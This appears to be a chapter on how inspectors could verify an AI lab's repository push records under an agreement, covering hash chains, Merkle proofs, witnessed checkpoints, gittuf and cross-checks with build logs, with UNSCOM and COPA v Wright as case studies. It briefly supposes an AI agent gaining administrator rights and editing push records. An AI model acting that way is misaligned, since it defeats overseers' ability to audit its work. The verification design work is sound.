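The careful forger in the earlier example deleted the entry for agent-7's push of B, then changed the old tip in Dana's entry from B to A. The edited log passed both of the inspector's tests. A hash chain would expose the edit, because each entry's hash also covers the hash before it, much as each commit contains its parent's ID:

- h1 = H(entry 1)
- h2 = H(entry 2, h1)
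- h3 = H(entry 3, h2)

Suppose the lab deposits h3 on Tuesday night and somebody edits the log on Wednesday. The inspector recomputes the chain from the two remaining entries and gets a hash that doesn't match h3.

Without the deposit, the chain can't reveal a rewrite, because anyone who rewrites the log can recompute every hash in it. Entries are unprotected until the next deposit. If the lab deposits a hash at midnight each day, someone has nine and a half hours to remove agent-7's push from Monday at 14:30 without leaving a mismatch. With hourly deposits, they have at most an hour.

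Deposits also help date entries. If an entry is missing from Sunday night's log but appears in Monday night's, the lab added it on Monday, regardless of its timestamp.

To check one entry against the latest hash in a chain, the inspector needs the hashes of all later entries. At Anthropic's rate of 30,000 merges a day, a 90-day log has 2.7 million entries, and their hashes take up 86 megabytes at 32 bytes each. That is manageable for an inspector who comes once a quarter, but awkward for a build machine that has to check an entry before every run.

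### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A Merkle tree makes the check much smaller by hashing the entries in pairs. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) defines it as a tree with the data at the bottom, where each node above holds the hash of the two nodes below it. The single hash at the top, the root, changes if any entry changes.

Suppose the lab logs four pushes on Monday and four more on Tuesday, and entry 2 is agent-7's push of B. L1 to L8 are the hashes of the eight entries.

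| Level | Monday's entries | Tuesday's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries | L1, L2, L3, L4 | L5, L6, L7, L8 |
| Pairs | P12 = H(L1, L2) and P34 = H(L3, L4) | P56 = H(L5, L6) and P78 = H(L7, L8) |
| Fours | M = H(P12, P34) | N = H(P56, P78) |

On Monday night, the lab deposits M, the root of Monday's log. On Tuesday night, it deposits T = H(M, N), the root of all eight entries.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. For entry 2, the lab gives the inspector the entry and three hashes, L1, P34 and N. The inspector then computes

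1. L2 = H(entry 2)
2. P12 = H(L1, L2)
3. M = H(P12, P34)
4. T = H(M, N)

If the result equals the deposited T, agent-7's push is in the log. The inspector hasn't seen any of the other seven entries.

A consistency proof shows that a later log starts with everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Here the proof is a single hash, N. The inspector hashes the deposited M with N and compares the result with the deposited T. If somebody had removed entry 2 on Tuesday morning, Tuesday's root would no longer be computed from M, and the lab couldn't find a value for N that made the hashes match. Most consistency proofs need more than one hash, because the earlier log rarely fills exactly half of the tree.

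Doubling the number of log entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log with 2.7 million entries, which is between 2²¹ and 2²², a proof needs about 22 hashes of 32 bytes, or roughly 700 bytes. The lab should also log pushes to temporary branches, where agents may run their experiments. With ten such pushes for every merge, the log would have almost 30 million entries after 90 days, and a proof would need 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

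### Signed checkpoints

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda adds a log of this kind to a server where people look up each other's encryption keys. The server publishes checkpoints, which are signed snapshots of the log. Each checkpoint contains the log's name, the number of entries, the root and a signature, in about 200 bytes. A lab that deposited one every hour would send less than half a megabyte in 90 days.

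The signature stops the lab from later denying that it sent the checkpoint. The checkpoint also records the number of entries, so the inspector knows how many to ask for. If it records 2,700,000 and the lab can produce only 2,699,999, the inspector knows that one is missing and where it was in the log. The lab might say that it lost the entry by accident. Valsorda warns that in the key server, losing the data behind a hash would look exactly like refusing to reveal it. An agreement should therefore treat a lost entry as a withheld one. Otherwise, a lab could delete the entry for B and claim that the loss was accidental.

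The lab should deposit hashes at fixed times, even if nobody has pushed anything. Otherwise the inspector can't tell whether a gap between deposits means that nobody pushed or that somebody delayed a deposit to edit the log.

### The reference state log and gittuf

Software developers already use similar logs, mostly to protect themselves from a hacked server. *On Omitting Commits and Committing Omissions* (Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues, 2016) describes one called the reference state log. Git lets developers sign a commit, but the signature doesn't cover the pointer from a branch to that commit. Someone who controls the server can therefore move a branch back to an older commit, and every signature will still be valid. In the reference state log, developers add a signed entry for each push, which includes the hash of the previous entry. Torres-Arias and colleagues reported a "modest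 overhead" for their prototype.

Jeff King, a Git developer, pointed out two weaknesses in an email exchange with Torres (2016). Someone who downloads a repository for the first time has no earlier entry to compare it with, so the server can pass off an old state as the current one. The server can also withhold the newest entries from anyone. An inspector on a first visit also lacks an earlier entry for comparison, unless an outsider has been collecting checkpoints since long before the visit.

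*Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into gittuf, a tool that works with ordinary Git servers. Each entry in gittuf's log gives the branch, its new commit ID and the hash of the previous entry, and is signed by somebody allowed to move that branch (*gittuf a signed log for git refs*, 2026). Entries stay in the log after a force-push. If Dana overwrites B, she can add an entry that marks agent-7's push as revoked, but B's ID remains in the log.

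Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested the log on two busy public repositories, those of Git and of Kubernetes, a program for managing containers. The log and its rules increased storage by 0.7 to 3.6 percent. Checking 1,000 pushes to Kubernetes took 22 seconds with rules for branches only, and nearly seven minutes with rules for individual files as well. At those speeds, one ordinary computer could check a day's 30,000 merges in 11 minutes with branch rules only, or in about three and a half hours with both kinds, though a lab's repository may be larger and slower to check.

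Several open-source projects use gittuf, and Bloomberg was testing it in 2025. gittuf's design document now lists it as an "incubating" project at the Open Source Security Foundation, up from the "sandbox" stage reported in the 2025 paper.

Gittuf would protect a lab under inspection better than it would protect the inspector. A server can't secretly maintain two versions of gittuf's log without the developers' signing keys, but a lab can both run the server and issue its agents' keys, so it could sign a completely new log in their names. The inspector would still need the lab to deposit the ID of the latest log entry outside the lab. Pushes from anyone who doesn't use gittuf also get no entry of their own.

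### SLSA, Sigstore and kernel.org

SLSA, the framework behind the provenance statements that link a build to its commit, also has rules for source code. SLSA's *Source* requires a server at level 2 or higher to record every change to a protected branch as it happens, with the time, the account and the new commit ID. The server must also block force-pushes, so Dana would have to add C on top of B, leaving B in the history.

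These rules cover only the branches that an organization enrolls, and only from the time of enrollment. A lab could enroll its main branch and leave out the temporary branches where agents experiment. It may also remove content for legal or privacy reasons without leaving a public record, although it must document how it handles such removals. If the lab runs its own server, it also certifies its own compliance with the rules.

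Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public log called Rekor where a lab could deposit hashes. The lab would sign each checkpoint and upload its hash with the signature. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the log returns an inclusion proof after a few seconds. The lab would have to store that proof and get a signed timestamp from a separate service, because the new version of Rekor no longer supplies one. Each year's entries go into a separate log, which Sigstore later freezes, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. Purdue University checks that nobody removes or changes entries, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*.

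Rekor would prove that the lab deposited a particular hash, but Sigstore wouldn't check the push records behind it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) similarly explains that, with signed software, an attacker with a stolen identity can add a valid entry, so somebody has to watch for entries that shouldn't be there.

kernel.org, which hosts the source code of Linux, goes further and publishes its push records in full. *Gitolite transparency log* shows a sample record with the account, the branch, both tips, the time and a list of the commits. Anyone can download the log and keep updating their copy. When kernel.org announced it in *Introducing the git transparency log*, it included records going back to 2013 and said that it immediately copied new ones to servers around the world.

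kernel.org's documentation admits that several of its administrators could fake a push record. It therefore invites developers to sign their pushes. The signature covers the old and new tips, and an administrator can't forge it without the developer's key.

### SHA-1 commit IDs in the log

A Merkle tree normally uses a stronger hash function than SHA-1, but the push records inside it still contain Git's SHA-1 commit IDs. If a lab had prepared two different files with the same SHA-1 hash before the push, it could run the one with a forbidden training method and show the inspector the harmless one, and the log entry, the inclusion proof and the deposit would all still pass verification.

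Standard Git rejects files made with the known method, so an inspector should recompute the IDs with an unmodified copy of Git rather than the lab's own version. A better solution is for the server to add a SHA-256 hash of the pushed data to each entry when the push arrives.

The same weakness affects gittuf and kernel.org's log because both store their entries in Git. Yelgundhalli and colleagues excluded weaknesses in hash functions from their analysis and plan to support alternatives to SHA-1.

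*Git Commit Hash Malleability* (2026) describes how someone without the signing key can make a second version of a signed commit with the same files, the same details and a valid signature, but a different ID. This doesn't let anyone make a commit that matches an ID already in the log. But an inspector who searches only for B's ID would miss a copy of B made this way. Comparing tree hashes would find it.

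### Pushes that the lab never logs

Deposits prove that nobody changed the logged entries afterwards, but not that the lab logged every push or that the entries were true when it wrote them. A lab could program its server to skip pushes to certain branches, or to log agent-7's pushes under Dana's account, and the hashes would still match.

An outsider has checked how complete kernel.org's log is. In *Monitoring the kernel.org Transparency Log for a year*, Linderud (2022) looked up all 90,281 commits added between successive Linux releases from version 5.11 to 5.17 and found every one in the log. Signed pushes covered only about 16 percent of them. Linderud didn't fully trust the checking program and presented the results as one piece of evidence rather than proof.

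Linderud's test would catch a commit that reached the main branch without a log entry. It wouldn't catch B if the server had failed to log agent-7's push and Dana had then overwritten B, because the test starts from the commits still in the history.

A lab could close part of this gap by having its build machines and GPU cluster refuse any commit that isn't in the log. Web browsers similarly require evidence that a website's security certificate is in a public log, and Go's tools check an inclusion proof for each public package. Before running B, a machine would require B's log entry, the 22 hashes and a recent checkpoint that outsiders had signed. Agents would have to wait for that checkpoint, so the lab would need to issue one every few seconds rather than every hour.

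This wouldn't stop an agent from running uncommitted code or downloading more code during the job. The lab also controls the machines, so it could switch the check off or keep some GPUs that never had it. An agreement could borrow SLSA's rule that after a gap in a control, an organization can claim continuous protection only from a new starting point. The lab would have to report when it turned the check off, and the inspector could look closely at what ran while it was off.

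Inspectors could also make surprise visits, watch some live pushes, write down their commit IDs and later ask for inclusion proofs. Like an auditor's sample of reviewed changes, these checks are better at detecting repeated omissions than a single hidden push. If the server skips 1 percent of pushes at random, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one skipped push. If it skips only B out of 2.7 million, the chance of sampling B is about 1 in 9,000. The lab might also stop skipping pushes when the inspector arrives, or use a server the inspector doesn't know about for the agents it wants to hide.

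Employees could help check the log if the server sent an inclusion proof to whoever made each push. A developer could keep the proof to show an inspector later, and would know that the push wasn't in the log if no proof came. But most pushes may come from agents, and an agent won't report a missing proof unless somebody has set it up to.

### Different logs for different parties

A lab could also keep two logs. It would show the inspector one without B and give its build machines one with B, so that they would run it. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier checkpoints. According to *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), people can't detect this unless they find out, without relying on the server, which checkpoints others have seen.

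Once they compare checkpoints, the deception is easy to prove. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) explains that two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots are strong evidence against whoever runs the log. If the numbers of entries differ, the inspector can ask for a consistency proof, which the lab can't produce.

Outside witnesses can automate the comparison. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a new checkpoint only after checking that it is consistent with those it signed before. The witness needs to store little more than the last checkpoint, and it never receives the push records. One honest witness is enough to show that the lab hasn't removed anything from the log shown to that witness. The build machines and the inspector should both require signatures from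 a majority of the same group of witnesses to rule out a second log.

With five witnesses, the choice of how many signatures to require looks like this:

| Signatures required | Witnesses who would have to sign both logs | Witnesses who can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring signatures from four of the five witnesses seems the best compromise. Two conflicting versions of the log would need eight signatures between them, so the lab would have to corrupt at least three witnesses to get both signed. The log would also keep working if one witness's machine broke.

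The witnesses have to be independent of each other, which is hard to arrange today. Transparency.dev reports that trusted custodians host 15 small devices built to act as witnesses, but one Google team, TrustFabric, operates the whole network. The site also reports that the team runs cloud-based witnesses for testing and was still preparing its production ones. Google would have a conflict of interest as a witness for an agreement that limits its own AI research. A better mix would be governments on different sides of the agreement, a university and a rival lab.

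Publishing the checkpoints on a public page would also work, as long as everybody sees the same version. *Fortress* (2026) proposes replacing such a page with the existing social connections among a log's users. At a lab, though, most of those users would be its own employees and agents.

### What the deposits reveal

A lab might accept deposits more easily than most other forms of inspection because a root contains no code, names or branch titles, and nobody can recover the entries from it. Deposits would also let the lab detect any edits to the older push records by a rogue administrator or an agent that gains administrator rights.

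Inclusion proofs reveal slightly more, since they include the hash of a neighboring entry. Someone who already knows most of that entry could try every employee's name until the hash matches. Valsorda had this problem with email addresses and solved it with a kind of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute. A simpler method for push records is to attach a long random number to each field before hashing it, then hash the results together to form the entry. The lab could then show B's ID and the time of the push to the inspector and prove that both came from the deposited entry, while keeping the account name hidden. If privacy law required deleting a former employee's name, the lab could delete the name and its random number without affecting the other fields.

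The number of entries in each checkpoint is harder to hide. A competitor who saw it jump from 30,000 to 60,000 a day might guess that the lab was running many more agents, or that a release was close. Anthropic has published its own merge figures, so not every lab will consider this a serious secret. A lab that does could send the checkpoints only to the inspector and the witnesses, or add dummy entries to keep the daily number steady. A lab that used dummies would have to open any of them on request, because otherwise it could refuse to show the entry for B by calling it a dummy.

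## Checking the records against each other

An inspector can find pushes that the lab never logged only by comparing the lab's log with other systems' records of the same work. If a build service tested commit B on Monday and the lab's repository doesn't contain it, either the build record is wrong or B has disappeared.

A program can make most of these comparisons, even for millions of commits. It takes more judgment to decide what a mismatch means.

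### Looking up commits and matching their content

The inspector starts by copying every commit ID from every outside record into one table, along with the holder, time, account and branch where the record gives them. Commit B might appear in a webhook message, a build run and an experiment tracker. Each appearance should have its own row, because the inspector may later have to decide which record to believe.

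The inspector then looks up each ID in the repository that the lab presents. The search has to cover everything on the server, including hidden pull request references and unreachable data, or a commit that is still on the disk will count as missing. Mockus looked up public commits in a processed table rather than in World of Code's raw data, and warned that the raw data might contain some of the commits counted as absent. The inspector also needs to know exactly when the lab copied the repository, since any commit pushed later will seem to have been removed.

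Some of the missing commits will have the same content as a commit in the current history, under a new ID. The tree hash stays the same if somebody changes only a commit's message, author or date. Squashing commits on the same base also keeps the last original commit's tree hash, because the squashed commit contains the same files. Rebasing onto newer work usually changes the tree hash, because the files then include that work too.

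After a rebase, the inspector can compare patch IDs instead. Git's documentation describes a patch ID as a sum of hashes of the changes to each file, with line numbers ignored. A change therefore keeps its patch ID even if other commits move it 50 lines down the file. It gets a new one if the rebase alters the change itself or the few unchanged lines that Git includes around it.

By default, Git also ignores spaces when it computes a patch ID. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line can determine whether the line belongs to a loop, so two changes with the same patch ID could do different things. The inspector should use the Git option that keeps the spaces.

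| What happened to the old commit | Same tree hash? | Same patch ID? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody corrected its message | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody rebased it onto newer work | Usually not | Usually |
| Somebody squashed it with the commits before it, on the same base | Yes | No, but the patch ID of the whole series matches |
| Dana replaced it with a version that lacks the training method | No | No |

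If a colleague squashes five of agent-7's commits into one, only the fifth has the same tree hash as the result. The other four match nothing, although they were steps towards it. The inspector should still read them, because the second commit may have added a forbidden method that the fourth removed.

The inspector can't work out either hash from a commit ID alone. GitHub's build entries may include the tree hash, but for a patch ID the inspector needs the change itself, perhaps from a backup, a review system or an experiment tracker. Without either hash, the inspector may still find weaker links, such as a push record showing that C replaced B, or a current commit with the same title and author time. Anyone can copy a title and a time onto different code, so the inspector can use these only to identify which current commit to ask about.

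The inspector then sorts the remaining commits by what the records show about their disappearance. A push record may identify the account that overwrote a commit. An experiment tracker may list a commit that no server received. The records won't show how other commits disappeared, and the inspector should label these "unexplained" rather than "rewritten", because inferring rewriting from gaps in the data was the weakness of World of Code's three-way labels.

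### Searching in the other direction

Looking up old IDs reveals removed commits. To find commits added later and backdated, the inspector has to start from the presented repository and look for each of its commits in the build and review records.

A build service normally starts one run per push, so if an agent pushes ten commits at once, the build record lists only the last commit's ID. That ID depends on all the commits before it, so the record shows that they existed by then too. For each presented commit, the inspector should therefore find the earliest outside record of either that commit or a later one built on it.

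Suppose that on November 10 somebody rewrites a commit from March 3, and that the build vendor still has its records for the whole year. Every commit after the altered one gets a new ID. The inspector would find this pattern:

| Date in the presented commits | Earliest build record that covers them |
|---|---|
| Up to March 2 | Within a day of the commit |
| March 3 to November 9 | November 10 |
| From November 10 | Within a day of the commit |

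The inspector can use the first break in the pattern to find the oldest altered commit and the second to date the rewrite. This works even if the lab has destroyed all the old content. A forger would have to add eight months of false entries to the vendor's records to hide the pattern.

A few long delays are normal, because developers sometimes keep a commit on a laptop for weeks before pushing it. Thousands of commits that first appear on the same day need another explanation. The lab may have moved a project from another host that day, in which case the old host's records should contain the same commit IDs.

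The reverse search doesn't detect quick rewrites. When Dana replaced B with C on Tuesday morning, her push would have started a build of C within seconds, so C looks normal. Only a search for B's ID reveals the change. Neither search can find a commit that left no outside record.

### Clock differences and expired records

Two servers' clocks rarely agree exactly, which matters when the inspector wants to know whether a build ran before or after a force-push. The inspector can estimate the difference from events that both servers logged. A build can't start before the push that triggers it. If some builds seem to start 3 minutes and 40 seconds before their pushes, the build server's clock must be at least that far behind the Git server's.

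With a few thousand such pairs, the inspector can estimate the difference closely and correct the build times. Repeating the estimate for each week helps, because clocks drift and administrators reset them. A difference of a whole number of hours usually comes from time zones or daylight saving.

Sometimes the inspector can order events without using clocks. A commit must be older than any commit that contains its ID, and the old and new tips in a branch's push records show the order of the pushes. A sudden jump in one server's clock around the time a commit disappeared would be a reason to ask who changed the clock.

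To distinguish expired records from mismatches, the inspector should note the dates of the oldest and newest surviving entries in each source and mark anything outside them as "not covered". For example, if the build records go back only to September, the lack of a build matching an August review is not evidence that the records conflict.

Expiry usually removes everything older than a certain date, so it is unlikely to explain a three-day gap in the middle of October or missing entries for just one branch. An outage could explain the three-day gap, but it would normally have affected the vendor's other customers too, and the inspector can ask the vendor about it. Because retention periods differ so much, the inspector should copy the records before starting any analysis, beginning with those that expire soonest.

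### An invented case with 1,200 commits

In a hypothetical case, an inspector gets three months of build records directly from a lab's vendor, and the records list 1,200 commits. The lab's repository contains 1,050 of them. Another 110 are missing but match commits in the current history by tree hash or patch ID, so somebody has rewritten them without losing their content. The remaining 40 don't match any commit in the current history by either measure.

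Review records from the same three months show 30 vanished changes, and 20 of these are among the 40 commits from the build records. To keep the example simple, each commit is a separate change. In a real inspection, several commits may belong to one change, so the inspector would have to group them before comparing the lists.

Together, the two lists contain 50 different vanished changes (40 + 30 − 20). The inspector can also estimate how many more are on neither list, with a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

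Here, the reviews serve as the second catch. The build records include 20 of the 30 vanished changes in the reviews, or two-thirds. If they also include two-thirds of all vanished changes, then the 40 in the build records are two-thirds of the total, which is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

| | In the reviews | Not in the reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the build records | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not in the build records | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
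| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

About ten vanished changes would therefore be on neither list. With numbers this small, chance alone could make the estimated total wrong by about ten in either direction, so the true total could easily be 50 or 70.

The calculation also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a vanished change with a review is no more likely to have a build record than one without. This is rarely true of software, because careful teams both test and review their changes, while somebody running a quick experiment may do neither. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate is too low.

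For example, suppose 200 changes have vanished, half from a careful team and half from quick experiments:

| | Vanished changes | In the build records | In the reviews | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| Quick experiments | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Both groups together | 200 | 90 | 90 | 65 | 125 |

An inspector who combined the groups would estimate 125 vanished changes, which is 75 too few. Separate estimates give the right total, but the estimate for quick experiments depends on a single change that was on both lists. If two had been on both lists, the estimate would have been 50. If no experiment had a review, the method couldn't count the experiments.

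Deliberate deletion is a bigger problem. If the lab had erased another 40 changes from both the build records and the reviews, the inspector would still see the same counts of 40, 30 and 20, and would still estimate 60. The lab could also make the lists agree by deleting every entry that appears on only one of them. Both lists would then contain the same 20 changes, and the estimate would be 20, so no changes would appear to be missing.

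The method is therefore useful for estimating how much ordinary record-keeping has missed, but not how much somebody has hidden. The inspector can rely on it more if at least one list comes from a holder whose records the lab can't edit. Even then, most of the 60 vanished changes might have innocent explanations.

### Checking a random sample

A program can look up IDs quickly, but comparing a build's container image with the source code, or asking a developer what happened, takes too long to do for every change. The inspector can do these slower checks on a random sample of changes.

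If somebody has erased 0.1 percent of changes, each random check has a 99.9 percent chance of missing them. The chance that all 3,000 checks miss is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one erased change. The table applies the same calculation to a log of 2.7 million changes.

| Share erased | Number erased | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
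|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 270 | 30,000 |
| A single change | 1 | About 2.6 million |

If the inspector has a reason to focus on certain records, such as those from the hours before a force-push or from the largest GPU jobs, it makes sense to check all of those and sample the rest.

The calculation works only if the erased changes are still on the list the inspector samples from. If the lab supplies the list and has already removed B, the inspector won't find B no matter how many entries they check. The list should come from an outside holder or an anchored log, and the inspector should pick the random entries only after the holder can no longer change the list.

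### Growth media in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) used this approach in the 1990s, comparing suppliers' records with what Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons, and UNSCOM had to verify that it did. Iraq said it had done only basic military research, with ten people and ten papers.

In late 1994, UNSCOM discovered that Iraq had imported huge amounts of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. The news agency JTA reported that the inspectors had written to several governments that December asking about sales of biological materials. It cited intelligence experts as saying that Israel supplied copies of documents showing that a British company had sold Iraq ten tons of growth media.

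Iraq admitted the imports but said that they were for hospitals. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), published in April, compared that explanation with other records:

| | Iraq's hospitals | The 1988 imports |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Under 200 kilograms a year | Nearly 39,000 kilograms |
| Packaging | 0.1 to 1 kilogram normally | Drums of 25 to 100 kilograms |
| Types | Many | A few, not including those that hospitals used most |

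At the hospitals' rate of use, the imports would have lasted almost 200 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed them for only four or five. Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM had evidence of more purchases in 1989 and 1990. Iraq's health ministry also kept buying small amounts through its usual channel, including a few kilograms of two kinds of media only months after another agency had imported more than two tons of them.

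UNSCOM found 22 tons of the media still in storage, leaving 17 tons unaccounted for. Iraq said it had sent the missing media to hospitals in regions where rioters later destroyed it along with the paperwork. Iraq produced documents showing some of the deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" those documents.

In April 1995, UNSCOM concluded only that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the media to make weapons. Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological agents in bulk. The *Note by the Secretary-General* (2003) from UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM, lists the suppliers' information among the evidence UNSCOM had by then. According to UNSCOM's own *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995), Iraq also admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads in August, after the general who had run the weapons programs fled to Jordan.

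The suppliers' records were convincing because the suppliers had made them for business reasons, years before anyone asked, and Iraq couldn't change them. Israel was Iraq's enemy and had a motive to exaggerate, so its copies alone would have been weaker evidence. But UNSCOM could confirm Iraq's four largest declared orders, and 22 tons were still in Iraqi stores.

Iraq's later accounts show how a false record can be too consistent. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) examined the figures for peptone, one of the media:

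| Iraq's account of its peptone | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Imported | 1,500 |
| Used to grow bacteria | 45 |
| Lost, wasted or stolen | 705 |
| Left in 1991 | 750 |

The last three figures add up to exactly 1,500. UNSCOM thought that Iraq had calculated the losses to reach that total, and had reason to believe that the main theft never happened. The import figure was also too low, because it left out several orders, including one for 100 kilograms. An honest count would be unlikely to match a wrong total to the kilogram. An inspector should be similarly wary of a lab that puts every commit it can't explain into one category that nobody can check, such as "temporary test data".

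The case also shows that a quantity left unaccounted for proves little. In 1999, UNSCOM estimated that at least 520 kilograms of yeast extract were missing, enough to grow about three times as much anthrax as Iraq had declared. American-led search teams found no biological weapons stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. The mismatch had exposed a real weapons program from before 1991, but the missing material wasn't evidence that Iraq still had weapons in 2003.

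### An online editor's history in COPA v. Wright

More recently, an English court used an online editor's automatic records to check a man's account of old files. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who described it in a 2008 paper. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the court to declare that he wasn't.

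According to the High Court's judgment in *COPA v Wright* (2024), COPA's forensic expert, Madden, reported signs of tampering in many of Wright's documents in September 2023. Wright then said he had the source files of the 2008 paper in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and that they would produce an exact replica. He kept them on Overleaf, a website for editing LaTeX files. When the replica was not exact, his lawyers said he had made minor corrections since publication.

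The judge ordered Wright to ask Overleaf for the files' history, but Wright was slow to cooperate. COPA wrote to Overleaf directly, and Overleaf pointed Wright's lawyers to the history feature in his own account. Overleaf declined to give the data to a group of Bitcoin developers who were also in the case, so the developers applied for an order to make Wright consent. His lawyers then produced a redacted version.

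His lawyers had said that he opened the account in June or July 2023, but the account number encoded the time the account was created, 8:21 a.m. on August 8, 2023.

The edit history covered one week:

| Date in November 2023 | Recorded activity |
|---|---|
| 17 | Wright creates a folder called "Maths (OLD)", copies the files into it and starts editing |
| 17 to 19 | He makes a series of changes over about 22 hours |
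| 19 | He copies the result into a new project called "Bitcoin" |
| 20 | He edits the main file for several hours in the morning |
| 20 to 24 | He makes more changes, then sends the project to his lawyers without mentioning them |

Wright testified that he had made the edits while demonstrating the software to his lawyers. The lawyers' letters gave the times of those demonstrations, and the edit history showed only four trivial changes during two sessions on November 20. His testimony also forced his side to give up its confidentiality claim over the two folders, so the developers received the complete history and could start rebuilding each version, which the format of the earlier spreadsheet had made impossible. An inspector should ask for records in their original format rather than as a summary.

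Wright had deleted the earlier folders, so the court couldn't use the history to see what he had done to the files before November 17. It also relied on other evidence to conclude that he had created the files in September 2023. *COPA v Wright* (Wortley, 2024), a summary from COPA's law firm, reports that the judge found forgery "on a grand scale".

The Overleaf records were convincing because the website had saved each change automatically as Wright made it. The judge thought Wright believed that Overleaf kept little or no history, which would explain why he hadn't been more careful. COPA also had evidence from a notepad manufacturer with no interest in Bitcoin. Wright had produced handwritten meeting notes that he dated to 2007, but the manufacturer had a printer's proof of that notepad design from November 2009 and said that it first shipped the pads in 2012.

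Wright's side offered innocent explanations, such as a complicated computer network and dozens of employees with access to the files. The High Court rejected them partly because the experts had already considered such possibilities and hadn't relied on odd dates alone. Several different signs supported each finding of forgery.

### Deciding which record to believe

Suppose the lab's push log has no entry for B, but a vendor's build log shows that B ran on Monday at 14:31, and Dana says she doesn't remember it. The inspector can ask the same questions about all three:

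| | Lab's push log | Vendor's build log | Dana's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the holder have a motive to falsify it? | Yes, if B broke the agreement | Probably not | Yes, if she removed B |
| Did a machine write it automatically? | Yes | Yes | No |
| When did it become hard to change? | Never, if the lab kept the only copy | On Monday, if the lab can't edit it | After the dispute began |

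The build log is the best evidence here. If the lab had deposited a hash of its push log on Monday night, the last row would change and the conflict would be much harder to resolve. The inspector would then have to consider whether the server had failed to log the push or the build machine had received B some other way.

A record is also more believable if whoever kept it had no reason to fake it, so the inspector can usually accept an entry in the lab's own log that shows agent-7 pushing B. But a rival company or an angry former employee might want the lab to look guilty, so the inspector should look for any commit ID they supply in a record they couldn't have edited.

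Automatic records protect against bad memory and careless notes, but not against an administrator who later edits the records. If the three questions point to different records, the one that became hard to change earliest is usually the best one to trust. A note that an outside auditor wrote and filed on Monday may be better evidence than an automatic log that the lab could have edited until Friday.

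The inspector should also find out where each system got its information. If the build service copies the account name from the push message, a false name in the message will also appear in the build log, so the log doesn't independently confirm who made the push. Similarly, three dashboards that read from the same database should be counted as one record, even if they look different.

### Ruling out innocent explanations

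Before suggesting that the lab hid anything, the inspector should test the ordinary explanations for each missing commit:

| Possible explanation | What the inspector should find if it is true |
|---|---|
| The build service made a temporary merge to test a pull request | Repeating the merge gives the same tree hash |
| A test created a throwaway repository and printed its IDs | The ID appears only in the test's output, and never as the commit that a build started from |
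| The commit belongs to another repository or a fork | The ID is there |
| An agent never pushed the commit | The tracker or the agent's machine has a trace of it, but a complete push log doesn't |
| Somebody removed a password | The lab replaced that password at about the same time, and the rest of the code is unchanged |
| A bot updated its own proposal | The push came from the bot's account, on the bot's branch |
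| The lab moved or converted the repository | Many IDs changed on one day, and a table links the old ones to the new |
| Somebody shortened or mistyped the ID | A nearly identical ID fits the same time and branch |

It also helps an inspector to know how many commits usually go missing at the lab, which the inspector could measure in parts of the lab that nobody suspects. If 40 of 1,200 commits are missing, that is ordinary if about 3 percent vanish everywhere, but not if the usual rate is 0.1 percent, which would mean about one missing commit. Madden made a similar comparison before deciding that the footer on one of Wright's documents was wrong for its supposed date. He reviewed more than 180 other documents from the same publisher to see which footers it had used and when.

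The inspector should ask the lab for its own list of overwritten commits and the reasons for them, and compare that list with the 40 IDs before showing the lab all of them. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq released documents only about things the inspectors had already discovered. If the lab says it has no list of its own, the inspector can ask about 20 of the commits and request any others like them. An honest lab with reasonable records should be able to find many of the remaining 20. If the lab's answer covers only the 20 the inspector mentioned, the inspector should look much more closely at the others.
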